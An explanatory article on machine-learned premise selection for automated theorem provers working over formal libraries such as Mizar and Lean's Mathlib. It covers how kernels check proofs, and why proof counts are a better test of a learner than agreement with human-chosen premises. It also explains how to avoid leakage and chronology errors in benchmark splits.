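# Testing learning systems against machine-checked proofs: the case of learned proof guidance

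## What are formal proofs, formal libraries and proof guidance?

Learned proof guidance is the use of machine learning to help a computer program prove mathematical theorems. The program works from a large library of definitions and earlier theorems, and the learning system suggests which of them to use or which step to try next. The field's oldest testing ground is probably the library of Mizar, a system for writing machine-checkable mathematics that Andrzej Trybulec started in Poland in the early 1970s. In 2003 Josef Urban released a translation of that library for proof-searching programs, and researchers have trained and tested learning systems on it since. The test is unusually strict because a program can check whether the system's suggestions led to a proof.

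### How a kernel checks a proof

A formal proof includes every step, while a proof in a mathematics journal skips most of them and leaves the reader to fill them in. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. There are too many steps to check by hand in practice, so people write the proof in a formal language and have software check it. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years and runs to some 500,000 lines, according to Hales, who led that project.

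The principle is easier to see in a very small proof. The tutorial for Lean, the system most popular among mathematicians, proves that "p and q" implies "q and p", where p and q are any two statements. In words, the proof goes like this:

1. Assume "p and q".
2. From the assumption, conclude p. The rule: a proof of "A and B" yields a proof of A.
3. From the same assumption, conclude q, by the matching rule for the second half.
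4. Join q and p, in that order, into "q and p". The rule: a proof of A and a proof of B together yield a proof of "A and B".
5. Since "q and p" followed from assuming "p and q", drop the assumption and conclude that "p and q" implies "q and p".

Lean's kernel, a small program that contains the rules of the logic and little else, accepts or rejects this proof. At step 4, the kernel looks up the joining rule, which needs proofs of two statements, confirms that steps 3 and 2 supply them, and works out what the rule yields. The final result has to match the theorem as stated. If step 4 had joined the two halves in the opposite order, the rule would have yielded "p and q", which doesn't match the theorem, so the kernel would have rejected the proof. The kernel doesn't use the meanings of p and q, so nobody has to understand the theorem to check it.

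Lean's tutorial explains that Lean treats each statement as a type, in the programmer's sense of a kind of data, and each proof as an expression. Lean checks a proof by checking that the expression has that type. Longer proofs also use axioms, which are statements that the system accepts without proof. Lean's reference manual lists three standard axioms, and a command prints every axiom a theorem relies on, so readers can see whether an author has added others.

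A kernel can be very short. Peano Lab's *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*, a page from a university course, describes a teaching system whose entire checker fits in 234 lines. The criterion, which comes from the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn, is that a small program that people can inspect should be able to check every formal proof. The rest of the software can then be large and have many bugs. Those bugs might stop it from producing a proof, but only the kernel can accept one. Kernels can have faults too, so Lean now ships with four other kernels besides the official one.

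### How a prover searches

Mizar, Isabelle, HOL Light and Lean are proof assistants, software that checks formal proofs written by people and, lately, by AI systems. An automated theorem prover, such as E, SPASS or Vampire, takes a conjecture and some premises (definitions and earlier theorems) and searches for a proof by itself. Hales uses "proof assistant" and "theorem prover" interchangeably, and Lean's full name is the Lean Theorem Prover, but checking a proof is very different from searching for one. According to Lean's tutorial, the makers of search programs aim for power and speed, often giving up any guarantee that the results are correct.

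The provers E and Vampire search for proofs by contradiction. They add the negation of the conjecture to the premises and derive consequences until they reach a contradiction. Suppose the premises are "every prime above 2 is odd" and "7 is a prime above 2", and the conjecture is "7 is odd". The prover adds "7 is not odd". From this and the first premise, it derives "7 is not a prime above 2", which contradicts the second premise, so the conjecture follows.

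*MizAR 60 for Mizar 50* (Jakubův, Chvalovský and colleagues, 2023) describes the prover's search loop. The prover translates the problem into clauses, which are statements of the form "this or that or the other", and keeps the clauses it has processed separate from those still waiting. In each round it uses a rule of thumb to pick a waiting clause, draws every inference it can between that clause and the processed ones, and adds the new clauses to the waiting set. It repeats this until it finds a contradiction or runs out of resources. A search typically processes thousands of clauses and generates millions, so its success depends heavily on which clauses the prover picks.

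### Formal libraries

The premises come from a formal library, a large interlinked collection of definitions and theorems that a proof assistant has checked. The Mizar team began the Mizar Mathematical Library in 1989. In *Theorem Proving in Large Formal Mathematics as an Emerging AI Field*, Urban and Vyskočil (2012) reported that it had over 1,100 articles, with more than 50,000 theorems and 10,000 definitions, all built on the same foundation of first-order logic and set theory. Lean's library, Mathlib, dates from 2017 and is now much bigger. In October 2026, Hales counted nearly 300,000 theorems, over 100,000 definitions and more than 700 contributors.

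People who write formal proofs reuse results already in the library. Someone who needs the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a standard bound in algebra and analysis, cites it from Mathlib instead of proving it again. Each proof in a library therefore records which earlier results it uses, and learning systems can train on that record.

Urban and Vyskočil call such libraries large semantic knowledge bases. "Large" means that they contain enough worked examples for a statistical method to learn which facts tend to help with which statements. "Semantic" means that every statement has an exact meaning that a prover can reason from. This combination was rare. The classic test problems for provers were precise, but many had only a few axioms and left little to learn from. Provers cannot use ordinary mathematical writing as premises, though there is plenty of it.

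### From Mizar into first-order logic

Provers such as E and Vampire cannot read Mizar directly. They work in first-order logic, which is built from "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there exists", while Mizar's designers wanted a language close to the way mathematicians write. Urban's MPTP (Mizar Problems for Theorem Proving) translates Mizar for these provers. *ATP and Presentation Service for Mizar Formalizations* (Urban, Rudnicki and Sutcliffe, 2011) describes how MPTP turns the library into an intermediate format and then into TPTP, the standard input language for provers.

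Much of the translation work concerns types. A Mizar author can write that x is a "non empty finite set", and *Reimplementing Mizar in Rust* (2023) unpacks the phrase into three conditions: x is not empty, x is finite, and x is a set. The translation has to state such conditions explicitly. *Exploration of Neural Machine Translation in Autoformalization of Mathematics in Mizar* (2019) gives the example of proving that x + n = n + x for every real number x, where n is some particular number. A prover needs the law that addition of real numbers commutes, but it must also prove that n is a real number, which Mizar's type system establishes automatically.

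So the prover has to handle many facts that no author cited. In one step that Urban and colleagues take from an article on cardinal numbers, the author cites five items. The prover's version uses eleven, and most of the additions are statements about types.

### Why a prover needs guidance

Even when the library is in a readable form, a prover may not be able to handle all of it at once. Urban and Vyskočil recall that in 2005 giving a prover even thousands of axioms was usually hopeless. One reason is that a prover combines facts largely in pairs, and the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of premises. 30 premises form 435 pairs, while 2,000 form about two million. Most pairs yield nothing, but every consequence joins the pool and can combine with what is already there. Most of the pool consists of true statements that have no bearing on the conjecture.

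Alama, Heskes and colleagues (2011), in *Premise Selection for Mathematics by Corpus Analysis and Kernel Methods*, measured how much the choice of premises matters. They gave the prover Vampire ten seconds for each of 2,078 theorems from 33 Mizar articles. With all the earlier material as premises (1,976.5 items on average), Vampire proved 548 of the theorems. With only the items that the Mizar proof needs (31.5 on average), it proved 1,105. With a cruder pruning that left 74 premises, it proved 1,023, so most of the gain came from removing the bulk of the irrelevant material.

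The low figure of 548 already includes help from SInE, a filter inside Vampire that chooses premises by the symbols in them. The short lists come from proofs that people had already written, so no such list exists for a new conjecture. The experiment shows how much a good choice of premises helps, but not how to make one. The gap is even wider on the whole library, which has close to 100,000 premises. Alama and colleagues cite success rates of 39 percent with the right premises and 14 percent without them.

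Premise selection means trying to make this choice for a statement that has no proof yet. It is one kind of proof guidance, which is any learned advice to a prover. Guidance can also be given during the search, for instance when the prover picks its next clause.

### What a run can show

A prover may find a proof, run out of time or memory, or find a countermodel, which is a structure where all the premises hold but the conjecture fails. A countermodel shows that the conjecture does not follow from the premises. For example, if the translation of x + n = n + x omitted the premise that n is a real number, n could be some other object for which the order of addition matters. The remaining premises would still hold, but the conjecture would be false.

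Urban and colleagues ran three provers on 51,424 Mizar theorems, allowing 30 seconds for each. They gave the provers the premises cited in the Mizar proofs, plus some background facts.

| Prover | Proof | Countermodel | Out of time or memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| E 1.1 | 16,191 | 4 | 35,229 |
| SPASS 3.7 | 17,550 | 12 | 33,862 |
| Vampire 0.6 | 20,109 | 0 | 31,315 |

Mizar had accepted every one of these theorems, so the countermodels almost certainly mean that premises were lost between Mizar and the prover. The last column is by far the largest, and its results are inconclusive. A theorem there may need more time, other premises or a different prover, since the three provers together proved 22,607 theorems, about 2,500 more than Vampire alone. TPTP's *The SZS No-Success Ontology*, part of a standard vocabulary for reporting prover results, warns readers not to equate "no success" with "failure".

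How far one can rely on these outcomes depends on whether the prover is sound and complete. A prover is sound if everything it proves follows from the premises. It is complete if, with unlimited time and memory, it would find a proof of every statement that follows. Complete methods exist for first-order logic, but Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no method can recognise every statement that does *not* follow. Some searches would therefore never end, and there is no general way to tell during a search whether it will find a proof.

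A sound prover makes only valid inferences, but it can still start from false premises. In January 2011 Piotr Rudnicki was writing a new Mizar article on graphs and found, to his surprise, that the prover could prove almost anything he asked. He had carelessly assumed, intending to prove it later, that every simple graph, including the empty graph, contains the empty set as an element. This assumption is contradictory, and every statement follows from a contradiction, so the prover had made no mistake.

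Guidance puts completeness at risk. If premise selection leaves out a fact that every proof needs, the prover cannot find a proof however long it searches. Advice during the search can also make the prover miss proofs it would otherwise have found. Jakubův and colleagues describe a safeguard against this in ENIGMA, their system that adds learned guidance to the prover E. When the model classifies an inference as useless, the prover moves the resulting clause to a "freezer" instead of discarding it, and takes it out again if the other clauses run out. Soundness needs no such safeguard, because guidance affects only which premises and inferences the prover tries. The rules of the logic stay the same, so even a bad learner cannot make an invalid step valid.

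## Why judge a learner by proofs found and not by agreement with human choices?

Guidance cannot make an invalid step valid, so a proof found from a learner's chosen premises is as good as any other. Urban and Vyskočil therefore argue that the learner's choices are right if a prover can find a proof from them. Researchers usually score a learner by comparing its choices with the premises in the human-written proof, but a learner scored this way can lose credit for finding a different, perhaps better, route to the theorem.

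It is standard practice in machine learning to compare a system's predictions with known answers, or labels. Alama and colleagues note that in fields such as document retrieval or the prediction of what customers will buy, the evaluation normally ends there. Urban and Vyskočil accept this for fields where "there is no deeper concept of truth available", only training data and test data. A shop's records show which book a customer bought, and no further test could show that another book was the correct answer. For a theorem, the label is only the set of premises that one author happened to use, and a learner's choice of premises can be tested further by trying to find a proof from them.

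A theorem can often be proved from premises other than the ones a human chose. Kühlwein and Urban point out in *Learning from Multiple Proofs* that textbooks typically give one proof of a theorem, but in first-order logic every theorem has infinitely many. Most of those are surely trivial variations. Still, when Jakubův and colleagues collected the automatic proofs of 41,504 Mizar theorems, they found 621,642 different combinations of theorem and premise set, or about 15 sets per theorem.

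### Recall and proof count

A label metric is a score for how closely a learner's choices match those in a recorded proof. One such metric is recall. Suppose the learner ranks all the available premises for a conjecture c and passes on the top n. Alama and colleagues define:

recall(c, n) = |used(c) ∩ advised(c, n)| / |used(c)|

Here used(c) is the set of premises in the recorded proof, advised(c, n) is the set of the n highest-ranked premises, and the bars denote the size of a set. If the recorded proof uses ten premises and the learner ranks eight of them in its top 50, recall at 50 is 0.8.

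The alternative is to give the n premises to a prover and measure the proof count, which is the number or share of test theorems it proves within a fixed limit. *MizAR 40 for Mizar 40*, an earlier evaluation on the Mizar library, defines premise selection as choosing the facts most likely to lead to a successful automated proof, a definition that does not depend on what a human author used.

Recall is an odd measure to maximise because it never falls as more premises are selected. Selecting the whole library gives a recall of 1, but Vampire proved only 548 of Alama and colleagues' theorems when given all the earlier material and a ten-second limit. It proved 795 with the same limit when given only the top 60 premises from their best learner, although those lists missed some of the recorded premises.

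Researchers can penalise long lists by also measuring precision, the share of the advised premises that the recorded proof uses, but they then have to decide how much recall to give up for precision. They can settle this directly by running the prover with lists of different lengths. In a series of five-second runs, the prover found the most proofs with 60 premises from the best learner and 70 from a simpler one.

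### Two proofs of COMSEQ_3:40

Urban and Vyskočil illustrate their argument with COMSEQ_3:40, a theorem about limits of complex sequences. As stated in Mizar, it concerns two sequences of real numbers, a and b, and a convergent sequence of complex numbers, c. The n-th member of c has real part a_n and imaginary part b_n. According to the theorem, a and b converge as well, and

lim a = Re(lim c) and lim b = Im(lim c),

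where Re and Im stand for the real and imaginary parts.

The human author and the machine used the same argument to show that a and b converge, but they proved the two equations differently. The human proof uses the definition of a limit. If L is the limit of c, then for any positive number ε there is a point in the sequence after which c_n stays within ε of L. The real part of a complex number is never larger in absolute value than the number itself, so a_n stays within ε of Re(L) after the same point. This shows that a tends to Re(L), and a similar argument covers b.

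The machine's proof combines two results that were already in the library:

1. The sequences a and b converge, as already shown.
2. By the preceding theorem, COMSEQ_3:39, it follows that lim c = lim a + i · lim b.
3. By COMPLEX1:28, the real part of x + iy is x and the imaginary part is y, for any real numbers x and y.
4. Taking real parts in step 2 gives Re(lim c) = lim a, and taking imaginary parts gives Im(lim c) = lim b.

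No ε appears in the proof because the ε argument is already in the proof of COMSEQ_3:39. Humans reason this way too. Mizar's library contains a human proof of a closely related theorem, in the same article, that cites the same two facts.

According to Urban and Vyskočil, the human proof of the two equations rests on the definitions of the complex limit and the real limit, while the machine's proof rests on COMSEQ_3:39 and COMPLEX1:28. The pairs do not overlap, so recall on this part of the proof is 0 out of 2. Recall for the whole theorem would be higher, since the proofs match on convergence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the record contained six premises for convergence and four for the equations. Selecting those six plus the machine's two lemmas would give a recall of 0.6 and lead to a proof, while selecting nine of the ten recorded premises would give a recall of 0.9 but no proof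 if the missing one were indispensable.

*Shorter proofs of Mizar theorems*, Urban's message to the Mizar mailing list, gives an example with complete lists of citations. The human proof of FUNCT_4:34 cites six earlier results, and the automatic proof cites two, neither of them among the six. A learner that recommended exactly those two would have zero recall against the human author's citations. The learner probably gave the prover a longer list, so its actual recall may have been higher.

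Jakubův and colleagues discuss the theorem FIB_NUM2:69, which is about the Fibonacci numbers (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, ..., each the sum of the two before it). If n is prime and a prime m divides the n-th Fibonacci number, F(n), then m divides no smaller Fibonacci number. The human proof in Mizar takes 122 lines and uses induction, and the provers could not reproduce it from the premises it uses. But the premise selector picked out an earlier lemma: gcd(F(k), F(n)) = F(gcd(k, n)), where gcd is the greatest common divisor.

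The theorem follows quickly from there. If n is prime and k is a smaller positive number, the greatest common divisor of k and n is 1. The greatest common divisor of the k-th and n-th Fibonacci numbers is therefore the first Fibonacci number, 1, so no prime can divide both. The prover needed 159 steps and 32 facts from the library. A learner that suggested every fact used in the human proof and no others would have failed on this theorem.

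### How often do the proofs differ?

These examples show that a label metric can be badly wrong about a selection, but not how often. An experiment from 2005 gives part of the answer. It used 12,529 theorems from Mizar articles that do not rely on Mizar's built-in arithmetic. A simple statistical learner, trained on earlier proofs, chose premises for each theorem from everything that came before it in the library. The provers E and SPASS then searched for proofs. One proved 2,167 theorems and the other 1,543, for a combined total of 2,408, or 19 percent.

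The same two provers had proved 4,854 of these theorems with the premises from the human proofs, so the learner's choices were much worse overall. But 329 of the 2,408 proofs found with the learner's choices, about 14 percent, used fewer premises than the human proof. Urban (2006) concluded in *MPTP 0.2* that even a simple trained system can sometimes be smarter than the library's authors, and expected the shorter proofs to help tidy up the library.

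"Smarter" overstates some of these cases. A proof with fewer premises may be harder to follow, and the count includes only cited theorems and definitions. The automatic proof of FUNCT_4:34, for example, also needed the background facts that set union is commutative and that disjointness is symmetric. But the 329 cases are enough for the argument about evaluation, because each proof leaves out at least one premise that the human author used. A learner that recommended exactly the premises needed for any of these proofs would therefore have scored lower on agreement with human choices. The figure also omits proofs that differ from the human one but use at least as many premises.

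A later experiment covered the whole Mizar library and produced 9,141 automatic proofs. Researchers compared them with the human proofs by drawing two graphs, each linking every theorem to the premises in its proof. COMSEQ_3:40 is an example from that comparison.

The effect also appears outside Mizar. Kaliszyk and Urban (2012), in *Learning-Assisted Automated Reasoning with Flyspeck*, tested learned premise selection on the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which Hales's team wrote largely in the proof assistant HOL Light. Their system proved 39 percent of 14,185 theorems. Some of the proofs were simpler than the originals, and some revealed duplicate theorems in the library. Kaliszyk and Urban write that the automatic proofs "occasionally" used very different ideas, which suggests that the premises humans choose are usually, but not always, a fair guide.

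### Which premises count as the human ones?

Even a researcher who only wants to measure agreement must first decide which premises to count as the human's. The author's citations are incomplete because Mizar supplies some facts automatically, and the article's imports include far more than it uses.

In *Dependencies in Formal Mathematics*, Alama, Mamane and Urban (2011) split each Mizar article into smaller ones containing one theorem or definition each. Their program then removed imported items from each small article until Mizar would reject it if any other item were removed. For Coq, another proof assistant, they recorded the facts the system used, including any it didn't need. Processing the Coq library took about 40 minutes, and processing the first 100 Mizar articles took about a day.

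Recall can change a great deal with the method used to list the facts a proof needs. The benchmark of 2,078 theorems used by Alama and colleagues includes 141 from an article called TMAP_1. The human-written proofs of these 141 theorems cite an average of 4.5 different results each. The minimised lists average 47 items per theorem, and an older rule of thumb for guessing the implicit facts gives 140. A learner that recommended exactly the 47 minimised items would have perfect recall against the minimised list, but only about a third against the older one. A prover given those 47 items would do equally well whichever list the researchers used to measure recall.

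### When label metrics disagree with each other

There are also many ways to compare a ranking with a list of labels. Coverage at 100, which is the same as recall at 100, is the average share of recorded premises that appear in the top 100. Another common metric, AUC (area under the curve), is the chance that a randomly chosen recorded premise ranks above a randomly chosen fact that is not a recorded premise.

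Coverage at 100 and AUC can rank two premise selectors in opposite order. Suppose a library has 50,000 facts and a proof uses ten of them. One selector puts eight of the ten at the top of its ranking and two at the bottom, so its coverage at 100 is 80 percent and its AUC is about 80 percent. Another selector puts all ten near position 1,000. Its AUC is about 98 percent, because nearly everything else ranks lower, but its coverage at 100 is zero, so a prover that takes the top 100 premises would get none of the ten facts.

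Jakubův and colleagues found something similar. They tested nearest-neighbour selectors, which recommend the premises used for similar theorems, and a graph network, a neural network that represents formulas as linked nodes. They also tested naive Bayes, the kind of statistical learner used in 2005, and combinations of methods. The table shows their results on theorems kept out of training. "Average rank" is the average position of the recorded premises, so lower is better.

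| Selector | Coverage at 100 | AUC | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour, four versions | 81.8–82.9% | 90.6–91.4% | 97–105 |
| Graph network | 86.3% | 87.4% | 72 |
| Naive Bayes, best version | 87.5% | 94.4% | 66 |
| Best combination of four methods | 91.5% | 96.6% | 45 |

The graph network had a lower AUC than all four nearest-neighbour selectors but better coverage and a better average rank. Its AUC may have been lower because it only re-ranked 512 premises that a nearest-neighbour method had already picked, so it could not rank any others highly. AUC depends on the ranking of the whole library, while coverage at 100 depends only on the top 100 premises.

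Jakubův and colleagues then ran the same version of their prover, ENIGMA, with both kinds of premise selection. It found 1,089 proofs with the graph network's premises and 870 with those of the baseline nearest-neighbour selector. Choosing between the selectors by AUC would have lost a fifth of the proofs. Choosing by coverage would have favoured the graph network, but no one could have known from the label metrics alone to trust coverage over AUC.

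Jakubův and colleagues note that they included the graph network's scores in the table only for completeness. In practice they used the network differently, passing on every premise that scored above a cut-off, which gave the prover fewer premises. The network's scores in the table therefore describe a ranking, while the 1,089 proofs came from the shorter selection. This weakens any claim that AUC predicted the wrong winner, since nobody measured the AUC of what the prover received. It doesn't affect the conflict between AUC and coverage, because both scores describe the same ranking.

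Naive Bayes beat the graph network on all three metrics in the table, and the combination of four methods did better still. Yet the strongest single method in the study took its premises from the graph network. The cut-off may explain some of this. It probably also matters that naive Bayes scores each premise separately, so several of its top choices can be slight variants of one fact, while the graph network can take into account how premises fit together. Label metrics count each recorded premise separately, but a prover needs a set of premises that is sufficient as a whole.

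### What a failed search shows

A proof is more informative than a failure to find one. If the prover finds a proof from the premises the learner selected, then those premises are sufficient to prove the conjecture, provided that the prover is sound and the translation from Mizar is correct. The conjecture then also follows from the whole library available at that point, since the library contains those premises. There may still have been a better selection, and the prover may not have needed the learner's help.

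If the prover stops without a proof, there are three possibilities:

- c follows from P, but the prover didn't get there in time.
- c does not follow from P, but it does follow from other premises in L.
- c does not follow from L at all.

A test on a formal library rules out the last explanation, that the statement has no proof, because the proof assistant has already accepted a proof of every test theorem. For a new conjecture, all three explanations remain possible, so a failed search does not show that the selection was bad or that the statement is unprovable.

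A complete prover will eventually confirm that P is sufficient when it is, but may search forever when it is not. Church and Turing found this limit, which makes first-order provability semi-decidable. In practice, provers usually run for only seconds or minutes, so they often fail to find a proof even when P is sufficient.

A countermodel is more informative than a timeout because it proves that the premises P were insufficient. The conjecture c may still follow from other premises, but any selection that proves it must contain at least one statement that is false in the countermodel, which is a hint about what was missing. MaLARea, a system by Urban and others that alternates between proving and learning, evaluates the library's formulas in the countermodels it finds and uses the results to improve its next selections.

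Such hints can be scarce. In the 2005 experiment, 10,121 theorems remained without a proof, and Urban and Vyskočil report no countermodel for any of them. In every failure, the prover ran out of time or memory.

A single failure is ambiguous, so researchers compare proof counts over many theorems, with the same prover and limits for each learner. A difference of 219 proofs, as between the graph network and the nearest-neighbour selector, is good evidence that one learner's premises suited the prover better. That evidence is specific to the prover used, because a selection may contain everything needed for a long proof and still add nothing to the count if the prover cannot complete it.

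### The case for label metrics

Label metrics remain in use, mainly because they take little computing time. To compute recall, a program only has to compare two lists. Running a prover takes much longer, and Alama and colleagues explain that they could not practically do so for every combination of settings they wanted to try. On their 2,078 theorems, at five seconds each, testing one combination takes up to three hours on one processor. On the 57,897 theorems that Jakubův and colleagues worked with, at 30 seconds each, it takes up to 20 days.

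A label metric can also compare learners on theorems that are too hard for the provers. When the study by Jakubův and colleagues ended, about a quarter of the Mizar theorems still had no automatic proof, even with human help in choosing the premises. Some of the human proofs run to hundreds of lines. On such theorems the proof count is zero for every learner, but recall can still distinguish a list with most of the recorded premises from a list with none.

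Labels are also useful for training on these theorems. Jakubův and colleagues divided the long human proofs into steps, had provers prove each step separately, and pooled the premises. This gave them 16,651 more training examples.

High recall of the human proof's premises may be worth little on a theorem the provers have not proved. The Fibonacci theorem was such a case until the selector picked out the lemma on greatest common divisors. Closer agreement with the human proof would have led the provers further into an induction they could not do. Alama and colleagues point out more generally that a learner can fit the recorded proofs more closely without leading to more new proofs, because the human route may be very different from the one a prover finds easiest. Jakubův and colleagues found that premises from successful automatic proofs typically make better training data than premises from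 human proofs, though researchers have such data only for theorems the provers can prove.

A stronger objection is that running the prover takes a lot of computing time, but this applies mostly to tuning, where researchers try many settings. They can use a label metric to narrow the field and run the prover only on the few learners that remain. Alama and colleagues did this, choosing their new learner's settings by its fit to recorded proofs and then comparing it with naive Bayes using Vampire. The new learner did better on both kinds of measure. Its top 50 premises contained 88 percent of the recorded ones on average, against about 80 percent for naive Bayes. With five seconds per theorem, Vampire found 729 proofs using the new learner at its best list length, against 652 using naive Bayes.

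## How is a fair test set up on a formal library?

A proof count depends on much more than the learner. In tests by Alama and colleagues, for example, the prover Vampire proved about twice as many theorems when given the premises from the Mizar proofs as when given everything earlier in the library. To interpret a proof count, a reader has to know where the premises came from, what the learner trained on, how long the prover ran and how the researchers chose the theorems.

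### The human-premise and hammer settings

In the human-premise setting, also called "bushy", the prover receives the premises used in the human-written proof, plus the background facts that Mizar supplies automatically. In the hammer setting, also called "chainy", the system has to find its premises in the library. Alama and colleagues explain that "chainy" refers to the chronological chain in which the library grew.

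The human-premise setting measures how well a prover searches when someone who knows a proof has chosen the facts. This is realistic for an experienced user who lists the relevant facts by hand. The lists can be long. Kaliszyk and Urban (2013), in their evaluation on the whole Mizar library, found an average of 328 formulas per problem, although the Mizar proofs cite only about 12 items each. In the hammer setting, the system chooses from about 150,000 formulas.

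Scores from the two settings aren't comparable, because one setting includes information from a known proof. In the study by Jakubův and colleagues, the strongest single method proved 56.4 percent of unseen theorems in 30 seconds with human premises. With premises chosen by a learner, the strongest single method proved about 40 percent in the same time.

The same study's best-known figure, 75 percent, combines results from different settings. It covers every theorem that any method proved between April 2020 and September 2021, whether people or machines chose the premises, and the learners trained on proofs of the same theorems during that period. The 43,717 proofs are still valid, but the figure doesn't estimate how often the system would prove a theorem it had never seen. The study's hammer score on unseen theorems was 58.36 percent, and the comparable figure from Kaliszyk and Urban was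 40.6 percent.

### Chronological order

A prover must not use later theorems as premises, because their proofs may rely on the theorem being tested, which would make the argument circular. *LeanDojo* (Yang, Swope and colleagues, 2023) enforces this rule for Lean by identifying which premises are accessible, meaning those that appear earlier in the same file or in a file that it imports. On average, 33,160 of the benchmark's 130,262 premises are accessible to a theorem. The restriction also makes premise selection easier. The learner's recall at 10 was 38.4 percent when it ranked only the accessible premises and 36.2 percent when it ranked all of them.

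Training on later proofs can make the test too easy, though it does not make an argument circular, since the learner only gives advice. A later proof may show which facts are useful with the theorem's concepts, and the person who first proved the theorem had no such proof to learn from. Alama and colleagues, like Kaliszyk and Urban, therefore retrain the learner for each test theorem on the proofs that come before it.

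Retraining a learner for each theorem, using only the theorems that come before it, takes 2,078 rounds of training on Alama and colleagues' benchmark. Kaliszyk and Urban could do this because their learners trained on the whole library in one to three seconds. Neural networks train far too slowly for this. The longest training run in the study by Jakubův and colleagues took 12 days. Jakubův and colleagues split the theorems at random instead, so most of their learners trained on theorems from both before and after each test theorem.

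They also ran one version of naive Bayes in a chronological mode, which excludes from training any proof that uses facts introduced after the conjecture. Its coverage at 100 on unseen theorems fell only from 83.5 to 82.7 percent. Neural networks may gain more from later proofs, but the study doesn't include this comparison for them. The rise from 40.6 to 58.36 percent therefore slightly overstates the newer system's improvement, though by how much is unclear.

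*Nazrin* (2026), which introduces a neural proof tool for Lean, uses an approximation that needs fewer resources. It sorts 170,180 theorems so that each comes after everything it depends on, and divides those from Mathlib into ten slices. It then trains the tool on one slice and tests it on the next.

A learner trained on theorems before a single cut-off and tested on those after it would score lower simply because later theorems tend to be harder. Using their best learner, Alama and colleagues proved 60 percent of the first 1,000 theorems in their benchmark but 38 percent of all 2,078, which implies only about 18 percent of the rest. Later theorems have more premises to choose from, and they are harder on average even when the prover is given the premises used in the human proof.

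### Near-duplicates and leakage

Leakage occurs when training data gives away something about the test theorems. Yang and colleagues found an example in Mathlib's file on quaternions, a four-dimensional extension of the complex numbers. Three theorems about the conjugate of a product appear one after another:

1. conj(a · b) = conj(b) · conj(a)
2. conj(conj(a) · b) = conj(b) · a
3. conj(a · conj(b)) = b · conj(a)

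Theorems 2 and 3 have the same proof, which applies theorem 1 and then uses the fact that conjugating twice changes nothing. If a random split puts theorem 2 in the training set and theorem 3 in the test set, the learner can succeed by repeating a proof it has already seen. Such blocks of similar theorems are common in Lean code.

Yang and colleagues therefore made another split, in which every test proof uses at least one premise that no training proof uses. Theorems 2 and 3 both use theorem 1, so if one of them is in the training set, theorem 1 is not a new premise for the other. The table gives the share of test theorems proved in one attempt of up to ten minutes.

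| Method | Random split | Unseen-premise split |
|---|---|---|
| tidy, a Lean command with fixed rules and no learning | 23.8% | 5.3% |
| GPT-4, with no training on the benchmark | 29.0% | 7.4% |
| Trained model without premise selection | 47.6% | 23.2% |
| Trained model with premise selection (ReProver) | 51.2% | 26.3% |

The theorems in the new test must be harder for reasons unrelated to leakage, because tidy, which cannot memorise anything, lost more than three quarters of its score. ReProver lost about half, falling from 51.2 to 26.3 percent. One likely reason for the added difficulty is that each proof in the new test needs at least one premise, which excludes many of the easiest theorems. The table therefore isn't enough to tell how much leakage inflated the random-split scores, though the four methods come out in the same order on both splits.

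Researchers can also withhold whole files, since similar theorems are often next to each other. In *DAPS*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared premise selectors on 1,000 randomly chosen Mathlib theorems and on 1,000 from withheld files. Three of the five selectors had higher recall on the withheld files, which might have been expected to be harder. Recall at 16 rose from 61.1 to 67.3 percent for an existing selector, LeanHammer, and from 66.0 to 78.7 percent for the new one, DAPS. Precision fell, so the proofs in the withheld files probably use fewer premises. DAPS led LeanHammer by about 5 points on the random theorems and 11 on the withheld files, so the choice of split also affected the comparison between them. Recall and precision were measured against labelled premises, and the number of theorems proved might follow a different pattern.

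A test set can contain duplicates of training problems even when the two sets share no identifiers. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026), a study of how to judge AI translations of problems into formal language, used such a split. Yet 298 of its 950 test items, or 31 percent, had exactly the same problem text as a training item, because rebuilding the data had given some problems new identifiers. The score was 0.955 on the other 652 items and 0.961 on all 950, so the overlap had made little difference.

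Other researchers remove duplicates before they split the data. *ProofEvolve* (2026) removed 9,586 exact or near copies from Lean Workbook, a collection of problems written in Lean, which shrank it by 46.6 percent. *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback* (2026), whose data consists of deliberately damaged proofs, kept all versions of a theorem on the same side of the split. It also gave every theorem the same name, so that a model could not recognise one by its name.

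These measures don't help if a language model's general training data included the library. For that reason, *AIProver* (2026) uses Mathlib only for training and draws its validation theorems from Mizar articles and textbooks.

### A worked case: 90, 5 and 5 percent

Jakubův and colleagues divided the Mizar theorems at random into a training set of 52,125, a development set of 2,896 and a holdout set of 2,896. (These add up to 20 more than the library's 57,897 theorems, so 52,125 is probably a misprint for 52,105.) The researchers trained the learners on the training set, used the development set to compare settings and decide which methods to combine, and kept the holdout set for the final score.

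Researchers need the development set because choosing settings is a kind of training. If they try a hundred settings on the same theorems and keep the best, luck will have inflated its score on those theorems, even though the learner never saw their proofs.

The final system proved 1,690 of the 2,896 holdout theorems, or 58.36 percent. A different random draw would have given a slightly different result. For a share p measured on n randomly drawn theorems, the standard error is

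√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.5836 × 0.4164 / 2,896) ≈ 0.0092.

A 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, or about 1.8 percentage points, so it runs from roughly 56.6 to 60.2 percent. The interval accounts only for random sampling from this library, not for leakage or the possibility that future articles will be harder.

Comparisons between two learners on the same theorems are more precise than this interval suggests, because an easy sample helps both. Only theorems proved with one learner's choices but not the other's can affect the difference. If b theorems are proved only with the first learner's choices and c only with the second's, the standard error of b − c is at most about √(b + c). The graph network's premises led to 1,089 proofs and the nearest-neighbour selector's to 870. Even if the two sets had no theorem in common, b + c would be 1,959 and the standard error about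 44. The difference of 219 is about five times as large, so it is very unlikely to be luck.

A test can also be unfair when the prover is itself a trained model, because a prover trained on one selector's output may work better with that selector than with others. Tao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning an Effective Premise Retrieval Model for Efficient Mathematical Formalization*, avoided this by training their proof-writing model separately, on a random mixture of relevant and irrelevant premises.

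### Time, hardware and software versions

The 58.36 percent came from a portfolio, a fixed schedule of prover and learner combinations that share one time budget. This portfolio runs 95 combinations in 420 seconds, the same total time that Kaliszyk and Urban had used to run 14 methods for 30 seconds each.

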